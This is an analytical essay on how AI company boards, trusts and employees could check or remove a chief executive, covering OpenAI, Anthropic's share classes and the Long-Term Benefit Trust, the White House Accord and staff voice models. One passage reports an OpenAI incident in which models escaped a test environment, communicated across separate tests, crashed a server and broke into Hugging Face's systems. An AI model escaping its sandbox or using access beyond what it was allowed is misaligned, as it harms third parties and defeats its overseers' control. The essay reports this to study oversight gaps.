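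OpenAI's employees can use the anonymous hotline that the company set up after the WilmerHale review. A separate policy on raising concerns lets them report breaches of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. These routes help against a chief executive only if someone independent of him reads the complaint. The natural recipient would be the company's Audit & Risk Committee, since the undertakings to California require all its members to be independent directors. But the California Attorney General's memorandum has no provision on staff complaints, so it doesn't guarantee that a complaint about Altman would reach this committee or any director. By September 2026 there was no public confirmation that the committee existed, according to Not For Private Gain.

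Anthropic has accepted anonymous reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable. Under the version in force in mid-2025, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about that officer to one or more directors, but the policy contained no similar promise for complaints about the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A report about Amodei would therefore have gone first to his co-founder Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic had appointed to the post in October 2024.

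The officer had to update the board on substantial breaches, but the officer, one of the chief executive's closest colleagues, was the first to judge whether a breach was substantial. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so a complaint may now follow a different process.

Channels like these give directors information but don't oblige them to act against the chief executive. If a hundred employees made the same complaint about a chief executive, the directors could read every report and still decide not to hold a vote. People who favour a strong board think this is right, because directors are there to exercise judgment. But it also means that the usefulness of a reporting channel depends on how good the directors are.

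### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is a single page, and signing it was voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and makes sure problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports.

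Under this arrangement, as in Schuett's proposal, directors hear from people whose job is to find faults in the company's controls. A chief executive would find it harder to tell the board that there were no problems if an outside auditor had just reported some. However, the accord's four layers concern models, and none includes a procedure for complaining about executives or removing them.

The choice of auditor is another weak point. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a column whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because a company that can choose and replace its auditor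 has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

So far the accord has produced mainly a timetable, which officials announced when they met the signatories on 3 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and committed to having minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that same January date to review compliance.

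OpenAI already has a committee with more power than the accord's, so adopting the accord would probably mean less change there than at companies without one. Meta and SpaceX may gain less from the accord than it seems, because the person who runs each company has the most say over who sits on its board. Directors who used the committee to challenge him could lose their seats.

### Whether directors depend on the leader

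The main objection to relying on a board is that directors get most of their information from the leader they supervise, and often owe him their seats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen made a version of this objection when OpenAI restructured, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Taken literally, this was too strong, because the nonprofit's directors had dismissed Altman in 2023, and Kolter has since testified to the two delays. But the dismissal lasted only five days and nobody resisted the delays Kolter described, so neither example shows the nonprofit overruling a determined leader with lasting effect.

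The worry about seats has some basis at OpenAI. Altman helped negotiate who would join the board after his return. Vélez and Vince run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment. OpenAI's undertakings require a majority of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies.

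Supporters of this view usually reply that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. That matters, because the head of a large bank doesn't need a seat on OpenAI's board to make a living, and so can risk annoying Altman more easily than an OpenAI executive can. But directors who don't need the money may still be unwilling to spend months investigating a chief executive whose products their own company uses.

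The worry about information is better supported. The clearest evidence is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the earlier warnings. In May a team at OpenAI had noticed AI agents from supposedly separate tests exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations.

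It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this before the attack. If it didn't, its authority was of little use. A right to halt releases also doesn't, by itself, stop a model from causing damage during testing.

Better reporting lines might not have solved the problem. Internal auditors and hotlines can get a concern past a leader who wants to suppress it, but only if staff have recognised the danger. The incident shows that part-time directors depend on what a fast-moving company notices and thinks worth telling them. It would be unfair to treat it as proof that Altman hid information from them, since the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

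People who favour a strong board usually answer that directors should have technical expertise and their own staff. Christiano's appointment partly meets the need for expertise. He has worked at OpenAI and evaluated advanced models for the American government, so he can ask why a monitoring system was off during a test and judge whether the answer makes sense. He is keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

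The foundation's lack of oversight staff is a bigger gap. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to give away money. Yet the foundation has an unusually strong right to such help. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the personnel, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could ask for a team of engineers to work for the safety committee, and the company would have little basis for refusing.

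The foundation's directors may not see oversight as their main job. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers. He answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was talking about research staff and may not have meant to describe the foundation's whole role. If he did, the foundation's extensive rights to information and help will be worth little, because it receives these only if it asks.

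If the foundation's board grew too close to Altman, replacing its directors would be difficult, because they choose their own successors and could keep appointing people who felt the same way. The attorneys general could ask questions at their regular meetings with OpenAI, and could sue if the company broke its commitments, but California's memorandum gives the state no power to choose new directors.

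## The view that disinterested trustees should hold the power

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. An alternative is to give final authority to outsiders who own no shares in the company and don't work there. These trustees would choose the directors and replace them if they failed to deal with a bad chief executive, but would not manage the company or dismiss executives themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to this idea, although the company added a powerful founders' share alongside it before listing in November 2026.

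### The case for having nothing at stake

Most people who might judge an AI company's chief executive would gain or lose money as a result. Employees own shares and want to keep their jobs, and investors want a return. Founders often have the most to lose. At the end of September 2026, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares, counting some stock options, according to Financial Express. At the listing price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

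Even an honest person with a large financial stake in a company can underrate the case for delaying a profitable model or dismissing a colleague. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They would lose no money if the directors they chose made decisions that halved the share price.

Trustees also keep more distance from management than directors do. A director who works with the chief executive every month may come to like him, or may need his cooperation on other matters. The trustees' main decision, who should sit on the board, comes up less often than the decisions directors make and takes less technical knowledge than judging whether a model is safe to release.

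The drawback is that trustees who neglect the job lose no money either. Their reputations may suffer, but only if outsiders notice the neglect.

Trustees can be biased by their beliefs as well as by money. In December 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* pointed out that at least two of Anthropic's trustees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic's leaders were close to the same movement, as were some of the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Altman. Shared beliefs could make trustees too trusting of a leader, or too willing to put a company at risk for a principle.

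One of those two trustees, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. By late October 2026 Anthropic's trust had four members and an empty fifth seat. Lichtenberg lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

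Trustees' lack of technical expertise may matter less for removing a chief executive than it seems. People who have run large institutions should be able to judge whether an executive is being candid with his board, which was the main issue at OpenAI in 2023. They would find it harder to tell whether his reassuring account of a model's test results was true.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

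*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who designed the trust, explained that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trust elected one of five directors at the end of 2023 and now elects four of seven. Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, divides the rest of the votes among other classes of shares.

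| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own, which has the only share | Matters put to stockholders generally, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
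| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | The same general matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The single Class F share's vote count adjusts so that it always holds 50.1% of the total vote. If the Class A shares had 10 billion votes between them, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. Anthropic can therefore sell as much new stock as it likes without weakening the founders' control.

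Dario Amodei cannot direct the Class F share alone. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can direct the share. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need a higher threshold. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split the way the Class A holders' votes do. Those holders include the founders, who together have about 1.7 billion Class A shares and may vote them as they please.

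The founders' share has no expiry date, but it can start to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews, the company takes the share back without payment after another 450 days. If the share keeps its votes throughout, one or two remaining founders could direct half the voting power for almost a year and a half.

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's S-1 and finds that the first left control with the trust, while a later one added a founders' share, Class F. Class F took no board seats from the trust, but it gave the founders a dependable majority on almost everything else. In *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, a business ethics professor drafting an opinion article calls the trust the best remaining way to hold an AI company's founders to their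 mission, but worries that the founders' control could in effect surpass the trust's.

### How trustees would remove a chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, so the trustees would have to act through the board.

If the trustees lost confidence in the chief executive and the directors refused to act, the trustees would first have to agree among themselves. If they decide by simple majority, three of the present four would need to be in favour, because a two-two split would change nothing.

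The trust could then remove some or all of its four directors and elect others. As the only holder of Class T, it would not need any other stockholder's support. Under Delaware's default rules, it could act by signing a written consent, possibly within a day. If two of the four directors already wanted the chief executive gone, the trust would only have to replace the other two to produce a majority of four on a board of seven.

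Next, the board would have to meet. Four directors are exactly a quorum, so the other three could not block the meeting by staying away, but all four in the majority would have to attend. Who could call the meeting would also matter, and the bylaws usually decide that. The chair, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

The new directors would owe the same duties as any other director of a public benefit corporation, and would not be the trustees' delegates. If they dismissed the chief executive on their first day because the trustees wanted it, they would struggle to argue that their decision was informed, as the statute's safe harbour requires. They would probably need days or weeks to read documents and hear his side. This would be fairer than OpenAI's process in 2023, but would also give him time to rally support.

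If four directors then voted to dismiss Amodei, he would lose his job. He might keep his board seat, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects. But the founders could not use their 50.1% to reinstate him as chief executive, because Class F has no vote on the trust's four directors. The protection of those four seats is the strongest feature of Anthropic's arrangement, and Meta has no known equivalent.

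A dismissal might also affect the founders' share. If a founder who loses his job no longer counts as a continuing founder, removing Amodei would leave six votes inside Founder LLC, making a three-three tie possible. In a tie, Class A holders would generally decide how to vote the share. If membership doesn't depend on working at Anthropic, he would keep his vote.

The trustees would still face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors, because nothing in the share structure would keep the staff from leaving. Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and could leave Anthropic together too, perhaps with many of its employees. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was one of the trust's aims, but she thought something like the Altman affair could still happen at Anthropic.

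### Who chooses the trustees, and what they can find out

Under the design that Anthropic announced in 2023, its board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. The founders therefore had a large influence over the choice of the first trustees but have no formal vote on new ones. As at the OpenAI Foundation, outsiders cannot easily correct a group that picks its own members.

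With such short terms, the simplest way to remove a trustee is for the others not to re-elect them. The trust agreement also allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. That might help against trustees who ignored the trust's purpose, but it doesn't clearly let the company or stockholders dismiss trustees for choosing unwelcome directors. It is also unclear whether anyone else can remove a trustee before the term ends.

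Trustees have fewer ways than directors to find out what is happening inside the company. The 2023 design required Anthropic to notify the trust of actions that could significantly change the business, but a dangerous shortcut in testing or a lie to the board might not count. The trust can presumably demand records as a stockholder, but it would need to know roughly what it was looking for.

In practice, the trustees' best source of information is probably the directors they elect. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But if the company misleads its directors, it indirectly misleads the trustees too. A trust that relied only on the board would be least likely to act when the board had failed.

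Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee for nominations and governance. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The trustees have the final say on their four seats, but if they rely on the committee for candidates, she will have helped draw up the list.

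### Whether stockholders can override the trust

Zach Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism of the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written while the detailed terms were still unpublished. What Anthropic and its lawyers had revealed suggested that stockholders could overrule the trust, change its powers or abolish it. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The trustees might never dare to make a decision investors opposed if investors could respond by abolishing the trust.

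Anthropic answered that the trust was an experiment. A new institution that answered to no owners might turn out badly, so someone had to be able to fix it. This is a reasonable argument for having some way to override the trust, but it doesn't establish how easy that should be.

The earlier charter set quite a high bar for changing the trust, with thresholds that included 85% of the total voting power and 75% of the board. Any group with more than 15% of the votes could therefore keep the first threshold from being met. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so at least three of the four whom the trust now elects would have had to agree. But the 85% threshold would offer less protection if a few large investors held most of the votes, because they could come close to it without persuading many people.

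Because of the listing, Stein-Perlman's criticism about outside investors largely no longer applies. The Tech Portal puts Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each, but the Class N shares created for such partners don't normally vote. Class A holders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, even if they all act together. If the old 85% test applied to today's general votes, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A vote in addition to their own 50.1% of the general vote.

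That calculation is only an illustration, because the old test may no longer apply. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but doesn't say what they are. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", Anthropic has replaced or supplemented the stockholder supermajority with a process that depends on people inside the company. His list of main findings doesn't explain how that process works.

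The founders would struggle to overrule unwilling trustees through Delaware's usual procedure for amending a charter. The procedure starts with the board, and the trust could replace most of the directors if it saw an amendment coming. The law also normally gives a class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would damage its rights, so the trust could refuse. The founders and employees would therefore need a special provision. A charter can state from the start that a share's powers will end or change if certain other people vote for that. Mowshowitz's reading makes most sense if Anthropic's charter works in roughly this way.

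If the provision exists, the trustees' independence would depend on its details. The provision would be fairly harmless if the vote took months and needed an overwhelming majority of staff. If the founders could win the vote in a weekend, the trustees' protected board seats would matter much less, because the founders could take away the trust's powers before new directors finished examining the case against the chief executive.

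### What employees can vote on

Class E is the nearest thing found to a formal employee vote at a leading AI company. Neither the cover of the S-1 nor the summary of the five classes in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* lists the "limited matters" on which it can vote.

Mowshowitz's conclusion suggests that employees can vote on changes to the trust. They may also have the usual class vote on amendments that would harm Class E, but neither would be a vote on who runs the company. Nothing on the cover suggests that staff could use their shares to start a review of Amodei or force a vote on his dismissal.

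Who counts as an employee could also be disputed in some cases. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, but Protos notes that he is not a member of Founder LLC. He should receive Class E if Anthropic treats him as an ordinary employee, but he would have neither kind of special vote if it treats him as a co-founder for this purpose.

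It is also unknown how the votes would be counted, and this could change the result. Suppose 100 early employees had ten Class E shares each and 900 newer ones had one each. With one vote per share, the early employees would have 1,000 of the 1,900 votes and could decide the matter alone. With one vote per person, they would have a tenth of the total. If the company counted employees' votes separately from the founders', employees could block a change the founders wanted. If it combined them, the founders might need support from only a minority of employees.

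Depending on these details, Class E could either weaken the trust or protect it. If founders can overrule the trust with employees' help, they may also be unable to do so without it. Staff who joined Anthropic because of its safety commitments might refuse to help take power from trustees who were questioning a leader's honesty. That would be a check on the founders, even though employees could not act first.

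Staff might not use it this way. The leadership decides whom to hire and dismiss, so over time it shapes the electorate. Many employees also own ordinary shares, which could lose value in a leadership crisis. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most holders' remaining shares are locked up for as long as 180 days. During that period, employees might think their savings would be safer if they voted to remove the trustees and keep a popular chief executive. OpenAI's staff had a similar motive in 2023.

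A secret ballot held after employees had heard the trustees' reasons would help, because staff could disagree with the founders without revealing it to their managers. But employees would still have a financial interest in the outcome, and the original reason for having trustees was that they had none.

### Whether trustees endanger investors

Stein-Perlman worried that the trustees would be too weak, but Fried and Reiter argue from the history of Ben & Jerry's that independent guardians of a company's mission are a danger to investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by pulling pension money out of Unilever, whose stockholders had never voted on the decision.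 The following year Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to its local licensee, and the independent board sued.

Anthropic's trustees could cause much larger losses, because the trust elects most of the board of an entire company, while Ben & Jerry's was one brand in a very large group. If the trust's choice of directors reduced Anthropic's value by 10% from the listing price, stockholders would lose about $110 billion and the trustees would lose nothing.

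One reply is that the trustees have less power than they seem to. They choose directors, who must still weigh stockholders' returns, but they cannot order Anthropic to leave a market or withdraw a model. However, trustees who want a particular decision can look for directors who already favour it, so this limit protects investors less from determined trustees than from careless ones.

The Ben & Jerry's case can also support the opposite worry, since Unilever got its way by selling the disputed business despite the guardians' objections. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) expresses this fear about Anthropic in its headline, which attributes the warning to Harvard Law. The article appeared in June, before the founders' share became public. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so Wall Street would now find it very hard to overrule the trust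 without them.

Anthropic's supporters can also point out that investors chose to buy. The prospectus warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. It also warns that the structure could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors. The Legal 500 advises other founders to disclose such control before selling the first public share: "The price will reflect it, and that is the bargain." Investors paid $83 a share, above the range Anthropic had first proposed, and the offering raised about $81 billion.

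This is a good answer for someone who read the prospectus and bought shares anyway, but a weaker one for people who will own Anthropic through a pension or an index fund. The Tech Portal notes that the company could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy the stock whatever their investors thought of the trust. Those investors would bear part of the cost if the trustees made a bad decision. People who own no shares would suffer some of the harm if a dangerous chief executive stayed, and they have even less say over who runs Anthropic.

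## The view that employees should be able to force a review

Directors and trustees depend on staff for much of what they know about a leader, but they can choose not to act on a complaint. Some writers want employees to have a formal power to force a review of a leader when enough of them object.

### Why staff

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues that AI changes too quickly for regulators to keep up, while people inside the industry "know so much more, so much sooner". Governments may ban useful work if they act early, or end up with rules that suit the companies if they wait. She wants AI companies to share control with their workers, whom she regards as the real experts. She doesn't think protecting whistleblowers is enough, partly because companies can offer departing employees generous pay in return for silence.

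A lone complainant may be mistaken, or may want the leader's job. Those explanations become less likely if 300 people from different teams make the same complaint. The 300 could still be repeating one rumour, since most engineers rarely deal with the chief executive. A long list of names is therefore better evidence that something needs investigating than that the leader has done anything wrong.

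Staff at AI companies are also hard to replace. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), employees at Google DeepMind's London office say that researchers there are scarce, that the personnel department worries about losing them, and that the company has had no layoffs in years. Models change so quickly that a new recruit's training may be out of date by the time it ends. These employees support a union, so they have a reason to stress their importance, but OpenAI's directors reached a similar conclusion in 2023 when nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave.

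That episode is probably the best argument for giving employees a formal way to trigger a review. They can already do enormous damage to an AI company by leaving together, and a rule that let them demand an inquiry would give them a less destructive option to try first.

### From a petition to seats on the board

The mildest form is a petition that obliges the board to investigate. For example, 10% of the staff could demand an inquiry. The board would then have to appoint an investigator with no ties to the chief executive, and the directors would have to vote on the findings within 90 days. They could still keep the chief executive, but they would have to look at the evidence and record their decision. This form has the best chance of surviving a legal challenge in Delaware, because it leaves the choice of chief executive to the directors.

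A binding no-confidence vote goes further, because it would remove the leader or oblige the board to do so. In Delaware, it would probably have to be in the charter, perhaps as a right attached to a class of employee shares like Anthropic's Class E. Such a vote is quick and hard to ignore, but most of the hundreds of people voting would not have seen the evidence. It could also help a leader in trouble. If Altman could have called a confidence vote in November 2023, he would almost certainly have won, and the directors would have found it even harder to keep him out.

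Employees could also elect some of the directors. Their power would depend on how many seats they filled. On a board of seven, one employee director could break a tie among the other six but could do little alone. Even one seat would be useful, though, because an engineer with a director's right to inspect records would know which ones to ask for.

OpenAI had employees on its board in 2023, but the staff had not elected them. A director who had to win colleagues' votes would probably have judged their reaction better than Sutskever did. An elected director would need protection from being fired as an employee, because the chief executive would still be their boss outside board meetings.

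### Proposals for AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for a rule that lets an AI company's staff force a review, including who can sign, how many signatures it takes, who judges the case and who can repeal the rule. Ferreras comes closest. She proposes that workers elect a second chamber to sit alongside the board, as stockholders elect directors. The two chambers would jointly choose the top management, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions. She compares a company run by stockholders alone to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons.

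She doesn't explain in her essay whether one chamber could dismiss a chief executive without the other's agreement. If either chamber could, workers would have a very strong check on the leadership. If it took both, the workers' chamber could block a dismissal as well as support one. OpenAI's staff could then have blocked the board's dismissal of Altman without threatening to resign.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers AI companies several options, including worker-run committees, German-style board seats for employees and special voting shares. As an example of special shares, it cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech company that gave employees stock with ten votes a share when it went public in 2021. The Project expects Ginkgo's employees to gain majority control over the board in time.

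Shares that carry ten votes each give the most power to whoever owns the most shares. If founders and senior executives count as employees, a scheme like this could strengthen the people it is meant to check. Giving each person one vote would give ordinary staff more power.

Ordinary stock has been of little use to Google's employees. In 2018, some of them joined an investment firm, Zevin Asset Management, in asking Alphabet to tie executives' pay to diversity targets. Irene Knapp, a software engineer, argued for the proposal to the stockholders, who voted it down. Meyer (2018), in *Google Employees and Investors Joined Forces to Demand More Diversity*, thought such proposals could not succeed in practice because the founders' shares carry extra votes, but he thought the campaign still publicly embarrassed the company.

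### The John Lewis council

At the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer, an elected staff body has passed judgment on the head of the company for decades. A trust owns the business on behalf of its employees, and it is governed by a council that represents them, a board, and the chairman. According to *The Constitution* of the John Lewis Partnership, this arrangement lets the company take a long-term view because none of the three seeks short-term profit. The company counts more than 3,000 elected representatives across the council and the smaller committees and forums below it.

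In May 2023, the council voted on two motions about its chairman, Sharon White. The company had lost £234 million and paid no annual bonus. Personnel Today reported that 85% of respondents to a staff survey that March had no confidence that the company could deliver its strategy. Council members voted first on whether they had confidence in the partnership's progress under White over the past year, and then on whether they could support her to take it forward.

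The Grocer reported that 55 of the council's 61 members took part. White lost the vote on the past year but won the vote on her future. The council's president, Chris Earnshaw, said that the chairman comes to the council every six months to give an update and discuss progress (FashionNetwork, *John Lewis chief survives confidence vote*, 2023). Members could therefore question White before judging her, which people who sign a petition usually cannot do.

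Splitting the question in two was sensible because a single no-confidence motion would have forced members angry about the losses to either stay silent or demand a new chairman. An AI company could similarly ask staff whether they want an investigation before asking whether they want the leader to go.

Neither vote could have removed White. The Grocer noted that the ballot, held twice a year, does not affect the chairman's position. Removing her would have required a separate resolution on the partnership's constitution, which Personnel Today called the most extreme outcome. People familiar with the partnership usually say the council has the power to remove the chairman, and this power makes John Lewis unusual. If the resolution needed two thirds of the full council, for example, 41 members would have had to support it.

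The council has also voted in secret. Retail Gazette's *John Lewis employee council holds secret vote* describes two ballots on an earlier chairman, Sir Charlie Mayfield. Just under two thirds of members supported him in the first, and over 75% did in the second. One member who voted against him told the company's own magazine that he needed his "faith restored". About a third of the council could thus withhold support from the chairman without causing a crisis.

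An AI company's staff might behave differently from John Lewis partners, who don't hold shares that could make them rich and are unlikely to all be hired by a competitor if the chairman leaves. John Lewis also isn't racing anyone to build a new technology, so its council can meet just twice a year, whereas an AI company may train and release a model between two such meetings.

### Employee directors in Germany

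German law gives workers seats on the boards of many companies. A German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. In large companies, generally those with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board. Ferreras notes that investors choose the chair, who has the deciding vote in a tie.

If each side has ten seats and all ten employee directors want to remove the chief executive, they need one investor director to join them. (German law requires a larger majority at first, but a simple majority is enough if the board can't reach it.) Employee directors can therefore give a minority of worried investor directors the votes to remove a chief executive, but they cannot remove one whom all the investor directors support.

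The best-known causal evidence comes from *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. They studied a reform of August 1994 that exempted newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees from giving workers a third of board seats. Slightly older companies still had to. Companies formed just before and just after the reform were otherwise similar, so a later difference between them was probably due to the employee directors. The economists found no effect on wages and, if anything, more investment in companies with employee directors.

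This is reassuring for anyone who fears that employee directors would vote themselves higher pay and cut investment. It is much weaker evidence that they would help deal with bad leaders, because the study didn't measure whether these boards were quicker to investigate or dismiss them. Workers also held a third of the board seats rather than half, and probably few of the companies resembled one with trillion-dollar ambitions and staff who own stock.

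### Votes that a board can ignore

Most staff votes against a leader have no legal force. For example, faculty at American universities sometimes vote no confidence in a president, but the trustees are usually free to ignore the vote.

In 2024 the staff union at the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, voted no confidence in its chief executive, Margaret Huang. Alabama Political Reporter's *SPLC Union demands removal of CEO Huang* reports that 92% of members supported the vote, though unions often give such figures as a share of votes cast. The vote followed layoffs that included more than 50 employees who worked on immigration. The union demanded Huang's removal and a part in choosing her successor.

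The board replied with a unanimous statement supporting Huang and the reorganisation. It said it respected the union's right to object and sympathised with the people who had lost their jobs. The union's chair complained that the directors had not engaged with staff.

An investigator could have checked some of the union's accusations. The union claimed that Huang had told the board of a sister organisation that the layoffs were due to a $13 million deficit, but had told the main board and the union that the reasons were strategic, not financial. The accusation may have been false, or the two explanations may have been easier to reconcile than the union thought. Comparing the minutes of two meetings would have settled much of the question. A petition rule would have required the directors to have someone do this before they announced their support. If Huang had told both boards the same thing,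 the check would have helped her too.

Petitions at Google have had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of employees signed one against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind employee said that a couple of petitions about military uses of AI, each with hundreds of signatures, had got no response, and that managers had given "non-answers" at staff meetings. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against a new Pentagon deal in spring 2026, but the company did not back down.

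*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees interviewed thought layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. If they are right, a petition that no rule requires the company to act on is least useful when employees feel least secure, which is also when they are least likely to resign in protest.

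### The union bid at Google DeepMind

The union campaign at DeepMind's London office is the most organised attempt so far by staff at a leading AI company to gain formal power. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the office voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98% were in favour. Nolan reports that DeepMind's other employees had no vote. The CWU and a larger union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff.

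The campaigners want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore its promise, dropped in 2025, not to build weapons or surveillance tools. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* also lists demands for an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Nobody was asking for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to be removed. But one researcher told Nolan that a union might win staff a seat in the company's ethics reviews "or even on the Alphabet board".

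Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition. On 20 May CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) predicted a formal ballot within months.

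Staff were still waiting for that ballot on 1 December. About 1,200 people can vote, and the unions will win recognition if more vote yes than no. Steinhorn's sources hoped that over half the office would take part. Meanwhile, a new British law has given unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British sites.

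The 98% figure is a poor guide to how the whole office will vote, because people who have already joined a union are the most likely to want one. In November 2026, staff at the British offices of the video game company Rockstar Games voted 75.3% against union recognition on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's employees had different grievances, and the ballot fell in the weeks around the launch of their biggest game. Still, a poll of union members there would presumably have produced a very different number.

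Even if the unions win, they won't be able to force a review of anyone. Their formal request covered bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* notes that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to fall outside the process. DeepMind's management holds that decisions about which contracts staff should work on fall outside it too. Google could choose to discuss these subjects, but the law probably wouldn't require it to.

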